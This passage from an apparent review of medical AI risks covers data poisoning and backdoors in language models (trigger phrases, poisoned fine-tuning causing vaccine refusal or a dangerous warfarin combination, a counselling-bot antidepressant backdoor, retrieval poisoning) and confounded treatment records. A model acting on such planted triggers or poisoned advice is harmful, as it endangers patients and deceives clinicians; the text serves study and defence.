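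These figures make the screen look better than it is. The supplement also gives its overall accuracy, 78.1%. Together, the three numbers imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. With so many harmful passages in the test, a screen that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 83%.

Harmful answers should be far rarer in a hospital. If 10 answers in 1,000 were harmful and the screen performed as it did in the test, it would catch nine of them but also flag about 560 of the 990 sound answers. Staff who had to review every flagged answer would soon stop reading the warnings. A better model's sound answers might match the graph more often, but the screen would have to improve greatly to be usable.

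The screen raises false alarms because it treats any claim missing from the graph as false, and no graph contains all of medicine. When the team used the US National Institutes of Health's Metathesaurus instead of BIOS, the screen recognised only about 11% of the harmless claims. The Metathesaurus has few links other than synonyms. For example, it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy.

The screen has a more basic problem with dosing. None of the relationships named in the supplement, such as "may treat", "contraindication" and "may cause", records an amount. If a model recommended the right drug at ten times the right dose, the resulting triplet would match the graph and the screen would pass it.

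The graph can also be wrong. Software built BIOS by extracting concepts and relationships from PubMed, so a false paper could add a false link. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024) describes an attack on this kind of source. The researchers used a language model to write a false abstract connecting a chosen drug with a disease, then mixed it with millions of genuine papers. They often succeeded in making the drug look relevant to the disease in a graph built from the whole collection. A screen based on such a graph would then confirm the false claim and might flag a true one that contradicted it. The defence therefore depends on the accuracy of the literature, which Alber and colleagues had classed as stable.

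None of three simpler fixes significantly reduced the number of harmful passages. The team told a poisoned model to keep to the best evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts along with the question, and tuned another poisoned model on 16,407 sound medical questions and answers. However, the retrieval test used only nine different abstracts, and according to the supplement, a model trained to follow instructions might make better use of such help.

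### A fixed number of documents

Abtahi and colleagues claimed in their review that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough for an attack to succeed, however large the dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, tested that idea most directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

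The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models need more text, so in the standard setting the smallest was trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document consisted of an extract from an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to learn to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some variation in the amount of clean text.

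The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team measured its effect by perplexity, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish. A rise of 50 marked a noticeable breakdown, and the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' answers by more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents, so the lower end of the range in Abtahi's review does not hold for this kind of training.

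The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German and with another that made a finished chatbot comply with harmful requests. In the chatbot experiment, the attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

A set of 250 articles may not be enough to make a large model say that a vaccine is dangerous. Unlike a trigger phrase, vaccines appear in a huge number of ordinary documents, most of them accurate. The number of false articles would probably have to grow with the amount of true text on the subject, as with false doses in a large set of records. Alber and colleagues didn't test this, because they set the poison as a percentage and changed the model size and the subject along with it.

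Two kinds of medical attack resemble Souly's experiment more closely. One is a false claim about a drug that hardly anyone writes about, so accurate text about it may stay scarce even as the dataset grows. The other is a backdoor that makes the model recommend a particular drug when a rare phrase appears in a patient's notes. Souly and colleagues say that they studied a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones may need more data.

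They also didn't test whether the backdoors in their pretrained models would survive the tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), however, three of four attacks measurably persisted through later training when 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned. For a gibberish attack like Souly's, 0.001% was enough. A hospital should not assume that a supplier's safety training has removed backdoors introduced earlier.

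### Poisoned fine-tuning

Companies build many medical products by fine-tuning a general model on a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning is the stage that takes the least effort to attack, because the dataset is small and each example has a strong effect.

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) chose one task each from prevention, treatment and diagnosis. They took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, the intensive care collection used in the backdoor experiments on hospital records, and had GPT-4 shorten them. For each patient they produced a normal answer and a harmful one. The harmful answers advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, added ibuprofen and warfarin to the prescription (a combination that can cause serious bleeding) or recommended unnecessary scans. The team fine-tuned models on data from 1,000 of the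 patients and tested them on the other 200.

As a control, the team also tuned each model on the normal answers, which separates the effect of the poison from the effect of tuning. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean tuning | GPT-4o, poisoned tuning | Llama-3.3 70B, clean tuning | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
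| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

These models needed no trigger and gave the bad advice to most patients. The harmful recommendations became more frequent as the share of bad answers in the tuning data rose, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only at around 75%. Anyone who read a sample of a dataset with that many bad answers would notice them. The realistic danger is therefore a finished model from an untrustworthy source, since the buyer never sees the data.

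Benchmark scores would not tell the buyer much either. Yang and colleagues report that versions of GPT-4o tuned only on harmful answers performed about as well as clean versions on three sets of medical questions. This is broadly right, but it slightly understates the difference for one model. The version tuned to prescribe the dangerous combination scored 61.2% on questions about research abstracts, against 67.7% for its clean counterpart, a larger gap than chance would easily explain. The version tuned to order scans did a little better than its clean counterpart on all three tests. A developer with a clean version for comparison might have caught the first model but would have passed the second.

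The team tried several ways to detect the tampering. They asked GPT-4 to tell malicious answers from clean ones, and its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would get about half right, so this figure probably covers only the malicious answers that GPT-4 recognised. The team also measured how much tuning had changed each model's parameters. The changes were larger in poisoned models, but it takes a clean version to judge what counts as large. Shrinking the largest values cut the success rate of X-ray attacks on Llama from 100% to 72% and did less against some of the other attacks.

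Rewording the question was more promising. Paraphrasing each request reduced the success rate of the fine-tuning attack by an average of about 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama. But an attacker can include paraphrased questions in the poisoned data, and in tests this removed most of the benefit for GPT-4o and all of it for Llama.

A low rate of sound recommendations doesn't prove tampering either. Before any tuning, the models in this study recommended the vaccine to between 8% and 100% of the same patients.

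### A backdoor that patients trigger themselves

The triggers in most backdoor experiments are strings that no patient or doctor would type, so the attacker has to insert them into a record later. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) instead used a phrase that patients might say unprompted, an expression meaning "extremely desperate". The phrase was meant to make models tuned for psychological counselling in Chinese recommend an antidepressant by name.

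In the scenario, two people contribute practice conversations to a developer, one playing the client and the other the counsellor. They can't change anyone else's data and know nothing about the model.

With 500 poisoned conversations in the tuning data, the models named an antidepressant in 82% to 92% of their replies to the trigger, depending on the model and dataset. The clean models never did. In ordinary conversations, the poisoned models named one less than 0.5% of the time, and their automated scores for counselling quality stayed about the same. An English version of the attack, with 137 poisoned conversations, worked 96% of the time.

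Xia and colleagues put the poisoned share at 0.52% to 0.58%, but they counted individual replies, and each poisoned conversation contains only one bad reply among many normal ones. The two clean datasets had 4,759 and 2,382 conversations, so the 500 poisoned conversations added to each made up roughly one in ten conversations in the first combined set and one in six in the second. Two contributors could hardly supply that many without somebody noticing how much of the data came from them. With 100 poisoned conversations, the success rate was between 8% and 19%.

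Two rule-based content filters removed none of the poisoned conversations for this attack, and a language model trained to spot unsafe replies removed 0.6%. These conversations are hard to filter because a counsellor mentioning an antidepressant to a desperate client does not look unsafe, and the fault lies in the pattern across hundreds of conversations. Defences applied after training helped somewhat more. In one model, a filter on its answers reduced the attack's success rate from 84% to 57%, and one form of additional safety training reduced it to 51%, while another form had no effect.

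The team also tried to steer whole conversations towards professional help or medication over 15 replies. The poisoned models gave this kind of advice in 75% to 93% of their replies, but clean models given the same conversation up to that point did so in 43% to 67% of cases. The difference was largest early on and usually shrank, since a clean model will continue to discuss treatment once the subject has come up. For this attack, the comparison with a clean model is therefore a much better guide to the damage than the raw success rate.

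### Poisoned documents at the time of the question

Retrieval gives an attacker a way round training altogether, through the store of documents that the software searches.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attacked systems that search by image. Given a chest X-ray, such a system finds the most similar X-ray in its database and passes that patient's report to the language model. The attacker can add a few records to the database but doesn't know which images doctors will submit.

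The attack has two parts. In the first, the team sorted the images into 40 groups and averaged each group. It then made changes too slight to see to 40 images, so that the search software would place each one near the middle of a group and retrieve it for many patients. These images made up less than 1% of the store.

In the second part, a language model rewrote the accompanying reports. Obvious errors tend not to mislead the model that reads the reports, because it has enough medical knowledge to correct them. The team therefore targeted points on which doctors may disagree. The rewritten reports changed an "acute" finding to "chronic", replaced one diagnosis with another that looks similar on a scan, or recommended a follow-up in six months instead of an immediate CT.

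Across five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, performance fell by an average of 8.78%. This average includes many cases in which the system didn't retrieve a poisoned record. On yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, GPT-5 scored 73 with a clean store, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Under attack it scored 63 or 67, depending on the search software. In cases where the system retrieved a poisoned record, it scored 50. Those cases were not randomly selected, so some of the drop to 50 may be because they were harder.

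The team tested three simple filters, which remove records that are unusual, suspiciously similar to one another, or paired with a report that doesn't match the image. The system still retrieved the poisoned records about as often as before. A hospital that retrieves only from its own approved guidelines is less exposed to poisoning than one that adds case records from many sources, but it still has to control who can edit the collection.

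The "bixonimania" experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a chatbot's false claim came from its training data or from a search. In 2024, preprints appeared about a disease that a researcher had made up, and chatbots later described it as a real condition. Preprints are papers posted before any journal has reviewed them, and both training crawlers and search tools can pick them up. One way to identify the source is to ask the same model with its search function switched off. If it still describes the disease, the falsehood is probably in its parameters. If a model's training data end before the preprints appeared, the falsehood can only have come from a search.

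The false text may also be in the patient's own record. Omar and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, inserted false recommendations into hospital discharge notes and found that language models were more likely to accept them than health myths from social media. Hospital systems read such notes routinely, and a mistaken instruction can enter them without an attacker if it is copied from an earlier admission.

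## Treatment records that mislead without an attacker

A model can learn bad treatment advice from records that nobody has tampered with. Even if every entry is accurate, the records may omit why doctors chose a treatment, measure the wrong thing, or describe the wrong patients. Most of the evidence comes from researchers or journalists who examined real data and systems, so it is closer to hospital practice than the poisoning experiments are. However, it rarely includes a count of patients harmed.

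### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one of these rules predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma than for other patients.

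The rule was true of the data because doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana's lecture *Transparent ML* (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The model received 46 facts about each patient, including medical history, laboratory results and X-ray findings, but nothing about the treatment that followed. It therefore attributed the effect of intensive care to asthma. A hospital that used its predictions to decide admissions could have sent home patients with asthma who needed hospital care to survive.

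Caruana and colleagues trained newer models on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Their preferred model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the resulting risk scores, so a doctor can inspect each curve separately. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but did not confirm this.

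Testing did not reveal the error. This model had the highest AUC of the five types compared, at 0.857. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so asthma predicted survival among them too. Correcting the error would probably have lowered its AUC slightly.

A developer can easily correct a model of this kind by setting the asthma score to zero or making it positive. Choosing the right positive number is harder, because the data contain few asthma patients who went without prompt care, and withholding care to collect such data would be unethical. The most accurate models the original project tested were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each variable a visible weight. The team could have repaired the asthma error in the networks, but the more serious problem was that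 it couldn't see what else they had learned. It chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma but was easy to correct, and never used the neural networks on patients.

Whether the prediction counts as an error depends on its use. Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers, who need to know how many patients will die under ordinary care. A doctor deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

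Missing entries can mislead a model in a similar way. Patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues think doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. A model that treats a missing result as a sign of lower risk is relying on a doctor's judgement, so its prediction may fail if the hospital begins to test everyone.

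### Two doses and two kinds of patient

In the pneumonia records, good care made a dangerous condition look safe. Models that recommend doses are particularly at risk of the opposite error, in which a good treatment looks harmful because the patients who received it were dangerously ill. This is the usual form of confounding by indication, in which a treatment looks harmful or helpful because of how doctors chose the patients who received it.

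Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who received either a high or a low dose of a drug, and its doctors usually gave the high dose to the sickest. These invented figures show the results.

| Patients | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 120 of 300 died (40%) | 50 of 100 died (50%) |
| Mild | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 40 of 500 died (8%) |
| All | 125 of 400 died (31%) | 90 of 600 died (15%) |

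Patients given the high dose did better in both groups but worse overall, because three-quarters of them were severely ill. A model trained without data on how ill each patient was can learn only from the totals in the bottom row, so it recommends the low dose.

The model would recommend the low dose confidently. Mortality differs between the two doses by about 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about five, so chance is not a plausible explanation. As in the earlier example of drug A, the model would also be well calibrated on held-out records from the same hospital. A reinforcement learning program with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death would make the same choice, because the low dose averages 70 points and the high dose 37.5.

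The error would show once doctors followed the advice. Under the doctors' original choices, 215 of the 1,000 patients died. If all of them received the low dose, half of the 400 severe patients and 8% of the 600 mild ones would die, or 248 people. If all of them received the high dose, 190 would die.

A developer who has a record of severity can avoid the mistake by comparing the doses within each severity group, but only if the groups are narrow enough. If doctors gave the high dose to the sickest of the severe patients, for reasons they never wrote down, even the comparison of 40% with 50% would understate the high dose's benefit.

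### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn doses from such records, recommends treatment for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids to restore blood volume and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such recommendations, the effect of these treatments on an individual patient is largely unknowable. A doctor therefore can't tell from one patient's recovery or death whether the recommended dose was right.

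Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the system as follows:

1. They took 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and described each patient every four hours, for up to 72 hours, by 48 variables such as vital signs and laboratory results.
2. A clustering program sorted these descriptions into 750 patient states.
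3. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible combinations.
4. Using 80% of the admissions, they counted how often each combination, given in each state, led to each of the other states.
5. They assigned +100 points to a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 to one who had died. The program then chose the combination with the highest expected score in each state, recalculated the scores and repeated this until its choices stopped changing.

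The team built 500 versions, each with a different clustering, and used the remaining admissions to select the one with the best lower confidence limit. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, where its policy had an estimated value of 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses had been close to the recommended ones.

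Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system needed clinical trials, but some of the publicity was less careful. A trade article, *'AI Clinician' can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, reported that the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. Old records can't establish that, because they show only what happened after the treatment a patient received, not what would have happened after a different one.

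The finding about matching doses is also weaker than it looks. Patients who received far more fluid than the system advised may have been deteriorating, in which case their illness could explain the extra deaths. Palmer (2019) discussed a learned sepsis strategy that used less fluid than clinicians did, and found it hard to tell whether such a finding was causal or only an association.

### The dispute over its evaluation

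In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the original team had also scored a policy of giving no one fluids or vasopressors. In most of the 500 versions, this policy scored higher than the doctors. Jeter and colleagues concluded that something was wrong with the model or the scoring.

The scoring method was a form of importance sampling, which estimates the value of a new policy from patients who happened to receive the treatment it recommends. Each patient's outcome has a weight:

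*w* = product over all decisions of *e*(*a* | *s*) / *b*(*a* | *s*)

Here *e* is the probability that the new policy would give treatment *a* in state *s*, and *b* is the probability that the doctors would give it. If a treatment was unusual for a certain kind of patient, the few who received it get more weight.

In the two-dose example, the method gives the right answer if the records include severity. Suppose the new policy is to give everyone the low dose. The doctors gave it to one in four severe patients, so each severe patient who received it counts four times. They gave it to five in six mild patients, so each mild patient who received it counts 1.2 times. The weighted deaths are 50 × 4 + 40 × 1.2 = 248 per 1,000 patients, or 24.8%. Without severity, every low-dose patient has the same weight, and the estimate falls to the misleading 15%.

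The method also fails when the records contain no suitable patients to weight. Hardly any doctor leaves a severely ill sepsis patient untreated, so the score for giving no drugs comes almost entirely from people who were well enough to do without them. The shortage gets worse when treatment involves a sequence of decisions. Patients in the AI Clinician's data had about 14 four-hour periods each. If doctors agreed with the system in 80% of those periods, only about 4% of patients would have received the treatment it advised throughout.

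In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) accepted this explanation for the no-drug policy but denied that it applied to their own policy. They argued that a system strongly biased towards healthy, untreated patients would recommend no treatment for most people, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

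This answers only the simplest version of the objection, because a policy can use more vasopressors on average and still undertreat the sickest patients, or score well because of the healthier patients in each state. Jeter and colleagues also overstated their case when they wrote that the scoring ignores deaths among difficult patients. The scoring can account for these deaths if enough such patients received the recommended treatment and the 750 states capture how ill they were. The dispute therefore depends on whether both conditions held.

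An earlier paper, whose co-authors include three of the AI Clinician's developers, gives reason to doubt it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) studied learned sepsis policies using 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III and the same 25 treatment combinations. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Most such patients in the data had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Almost none had received minimal treatment, so the program favoured an option with very few recorded outcomes over options with poor ones.

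The recommendations were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on 26% of treatments. With 200 states instead of 100, agreement fell to 14%. Most of the advice therefore depended on an arbitrary technical choice.

They considered all the importance sampling methods unreliable for this problem. Simulating patients with the learned model gave more stable estimates, but they were far too high. Because the scoring gave less weight to later rewards, saving every patient would have scored about 50 points over a typical stay. The simulation estimated about 70, which would require saving every patient and also shortening the average stay from 13 four-hour periods to fewer than six.

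Komorowski and colleagues defended the AI Clinician's own model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. This shows that the model can reproduce the average result of past care, but it is much weaker evidence about the policy that matters, which departs from past care.

They also argued that the system avoids treatments that doctors almost never use. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time. But in the other 237, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

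Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour periods. Blood pressure can collapse and recover within minutes of starting a vasopressor. When the readings are averaged over four hours, the record may show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug, and the model may learn to give it to people who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. On vasopressors for patients with normal pressure, they replied that doctors don't know the best time to start the drug, and that a system that only copied current practice could never improve on it. That is a fair defence of the research, but it can't show that any particular departure from practice is an improvement.

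The critics' most vivid evidence was also their weakest. They built their own version of the model with one-hour periods and trained it on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. They then showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended nothing. Komorowski and colleagues correctly replied that this was a different model trained on a different group, and that one selected patient proves little.

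In their reply, they described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients and acknowledged that it could have learned some incorrect decisions. Researchers from the same group later added limits on doses. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), who also include some of the original developers, write in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* that the best doses for individual sepsis patients remain unknown. None of this shows that the AI Clinician's advice was wrong, though the evaluation could not show that it was right.

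Simulated patients allow a clearer test, because the researcher can calculate what each treatment would have done. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a review, describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in which standard methods overestimated how well a learned policy would do in a simplified sepsis simulator. The review cites this as evidence that reinforcement learning is vulnerable to causes missing from the records. To catch such errors, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) suggest that clinicians inspect cases in which a model recommends unexpectedly aggressive treatment or predicts a surprisingly good outcome, and compare the simulated course of the illness with what happened in hospital. Clinicians can spot a missing fact this way only if they know or can guess what it was.

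### Cost in place of illness

The AI Clinician was at least trained to improve survival, which is what patients want. Many systems are instead trained to predict a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of the outcome that matters.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. This program and others like it affected millions of people. The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted their future health care costs. The substitution looks reasonable because sick people usually cost more to treat.

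Cost is a misleading measure of medical need when equally sick people receive different amounts of care. Suppose two patients have the same diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly and receives $10,000 of care a year. The other can't easily reach a clinic and receives $6,000. A program that ranks need by predicted cost will rank the second patient lower even if its predictions are perfect, although difficulty reaching a clinic is a reason to offer more help.

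At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Less money had been spent on their care because they had less access to it. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A test of the program's cost predictions would not have revealed this problem, because they were about equally accurate for both groups. The researchers found it by comparing the program's scores with the patients' actual health. The remedy is to have the program predict something closer to illness.

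Dosing models face the same choice of label. The prescribed dose is easy to find in the records, but it isn't necessarily the dose the patient needed. Jagielski and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their warfarin experiments by keeping only patients whose INR was in range, so that each recorded dose had worked.

### Oxygen readings and skin colour

Even if a developer chooses the right quantity, the instrument that measures it may be less accurate for some patients. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses the light that passes through to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device can read too high in people with darker skin.

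*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect by comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within minutes, which are more accurate. Most doctors would find an oximeter reading between 92% and 96% acceptable. At a Michigan hospital, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of such readings for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. The study used recorded race, which is only a rough guide to skin colour. It did not test any AI system, so what follows about models is an inference from how they learn.

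The error can enter a model in three ways. First, the reading may be an input to the model. A model that recommends oxygen below a reading of 92% would miss about 117 dangerously low levels in every 1,000 of these readings from Black patients, compared with 36 in every 1,000 from White patients.

Second, developers may use the oximeter reading as the label. If they define low oxygen as a reading below 88%, they will record all 117 of those cases as normal. The model will learn to classify them as normal, and a test against the same labels will score those errors as correct.

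Third, the doctors whose decisions the model learns from saw the same false readings. They may have withheld oxygen or other treatment from patients who needed it, and a model that imitates them will do the same even if it never receives an oximeter reading.

Arterial blood samples provide a better label, but doctors usually order them for patients they are already worried about. A model trained only on those patients has few examples of patients whose low oxygen nobody suspected. A hospital would need arterial samples from a broader group of patients to measure the problem properly.

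### Invented patients in Watson for Oncology

Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, trained Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that suggested cancer treatments. In July 2018, Ross and Swetlitz reported in the health news outlet *STAT* that internal IBM presentations from the previous year described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and traced problems to the training material. The specialists had used invented rather than real patients, from roughly a hundred to a little over six hundred for each type of cancer. The recommended treatments reflected the preferences of a few doctors.

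Invented patients raise no privacy problems, and specialists can include rare combinations of conditions. But the cases contain only the complications the specialists thought of, and each treatment is an opinion, with no outcome to show whether it would have worked. A system trained on these cases can match the specialists' choices perfectly and still give advice that suits their hospital better than a hospital with different patients, drugs or budgets.

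In the most widely repeated example, Watson suggested chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning about serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the suggestion came from a test of the system and involved no real patient. IBM answered that it had improved the product in response to client feedback and new scientific evidence, and that hospitals around the world were using it.

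The internal presentations are evidence that people within IBM knew of unsafe recommendations. They don't establish that any patient received one, and the report identified no patient harmed by the advice. They also don't prove that the invented cases caused the error about bleeding, because a missing safety rule could have produced the same recommendation with any training data.

### Advice that changes with the patient's description

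Researchers can look for bias in a language model without seeing its training data, by changing one detail about a patient and asking the same question again.

In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real and half invented. Each case appeared in 32 versions, one without a social description and 31 with different ones, covering characteristics such as race, income, housing and sexual orientation. The symptoms and test results stayed the same. The models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

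Bias can lead to too much treatment as well as too little. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and basic tests or no tests more often for those described as having a low income. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay, bisexual and transgender patients about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They also recommended urgent care and invasive procedures more often for patients described as Black or homeless.

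In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, Bouguettaya, Stuart and Aboujaoude (2025) tested four models on ten psychiatric cases, with the patient's race unstated, implied or stated. Race had little effect on the diagnosis but more on the recommended treatment. In a case of attention deficit disorder, for example, some models left out medication when the case stated that the patient was African American. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the pattern suggests that a hospital should not assume a model's treatment advice is fair because its diagnoses are.

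These experiments show that the description changed the model's advice, provided the researchers repeated each question often enough to rule out random variation. They do not show why the model responds to the description. Its training text may describe biased care or contain stereotypes. The people who rated its answers during later training may have preferred certain responses, or developers may have overcorrected for known discrimination. Not every difference is a mistake, because a social detail can be medically relevant. For example, a homeless patient may need admission because they have nowhere safe to recover.

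The closest evidence on training data is indirect, because it concerns links between diseases and demographic groups rather than treatment advice. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) measured how often The Pile, a training dataset, mentions diseases alongside different demographic groups. It compared these counts with the associations in language models and with actual US disease rates. The models' associations often differed substantially from the real rates, which makes training text a plausible source of bias.

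To establish the cause, researchers would have to train two models on data that differ only in the suspect text, then compare their advice for the same patients. Yang and colleagues made that kind of comparison when they tuned models on normal and harmful answers. Their results show that training examples can change treatment advice, but not that they produced the demographic differences in commercial models, whose developers rarely publish their training data.

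## Why a plausible explanation can hide bad training data

Many clinical AI systems give reasons for their advice, such as a list of the facts that raised or lowered a recommended dose. US rules for this software depend partly on whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation. But an explanation only shows how the model reached its recommendation, which may still be wrong for the patient. If the model learned from false records, the explanation can be accurate and sound sensible even when the dose is harmful.

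The evidence here comes from models in which researchers planted faults, an audit of COVID-19 models built on public data, and trials in which clinicians judged written cases. None of it concerns a poisoned model in use at a hospital.

### Sensible reasons for the wrong dose

Explanations of a predicted number often take an additive form:

*f*(*x*) = *φ*₀ + Σ*φ*ᵢ

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output for patient *x*. The baseline, *φ*₀, is usually the model's average output for a reference group of patients. Each *φ*ᵢ is the contribution of one fact about this patient, and the contributions add up to the difference between *f*(*x*) and the baseline.

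In a linear model, a variable's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. If the model subtracts 0.05 mg for each year of age and the patient is 20 years older than average, age contributes −1.0 mg. The table uses invented figures to show full explanations for this patient from a clean model and from one trained on falsified doses.

| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
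|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.0 mg | 8.0 mg |
| Age | −1.0 mg | −1.0 mg |
| Interacting drug | −1.0 mg | −1.0 mg |
| Weight | +0.5 mg | +0.5 mg |
| Recommended dose | 3.5 mg | 6.5 mg |

The poisoned model recommends 86% more of the drug but lists the same reasons as before. Those reasons are still medically sound, since older patients often need less of a drug and heavier patients often need more.

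Falsified data can easily have this effect. Suppose someone adds 3 mg to every dose in the training records, or a faulty cleaning script does. A linear model can fit the new records exactly as well as it fitted the true ones by keeping its old weights and raising its constant by 3 mg. No other weights fit better, so training changes only the constant. The explanation correctly shows how the model arrived at 6.5 mg.

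A pharmacist who saw the baseline might recognise that 8.0 mg is too high for an average patient. But a display that lists only the patient's most important factors may omit the baseline, because it isn't specific to the patient. If the display includes the baseline, a hospital can compare it with the average dose its own patients need.

### Explanations corrected to match medical opinion

Neural networks have no simple weights that show how much each fact about a patient contributed to the output, so software estimates the contributions. It replaces some of the patient's data with other values and records how the output changes. A common measure, the Shapley value, is the average change in the output when the software adds a fact to each possible combination of the other facts. Suppose kidney disease alone lowers a dose by 1 mg, an interacting drug alone also lowers it by 1 mg, and the two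 together lower it by 3 mg. The Shapley value of each is −1.5 mg, which doesn't show that the two together lower the dose by 1 mg more than the sum of their separate effects.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to a neural network that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. This method lists combinations of factors separately, so in the example it would show −1 mg for each factor and another −1 mg for the pair. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai introduced the dosing system in December 2022, and its screen shows the ten most important items for each dose.

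Some of the early explanations contradicted medical knowledge. The day before, one patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down from 6 units to 3, and his blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The explanation listed this combination as a reason to lower the next dose, when it is a reason to raise it. The team added penalties for contributions that conflicted with clinical guidelines and expert advice. In the corrected explanation, the same combination raised the dose. Three endocrinologists judged 52.5% of the original items and 74.3% of the corrected ones correct in factor, direction and size.

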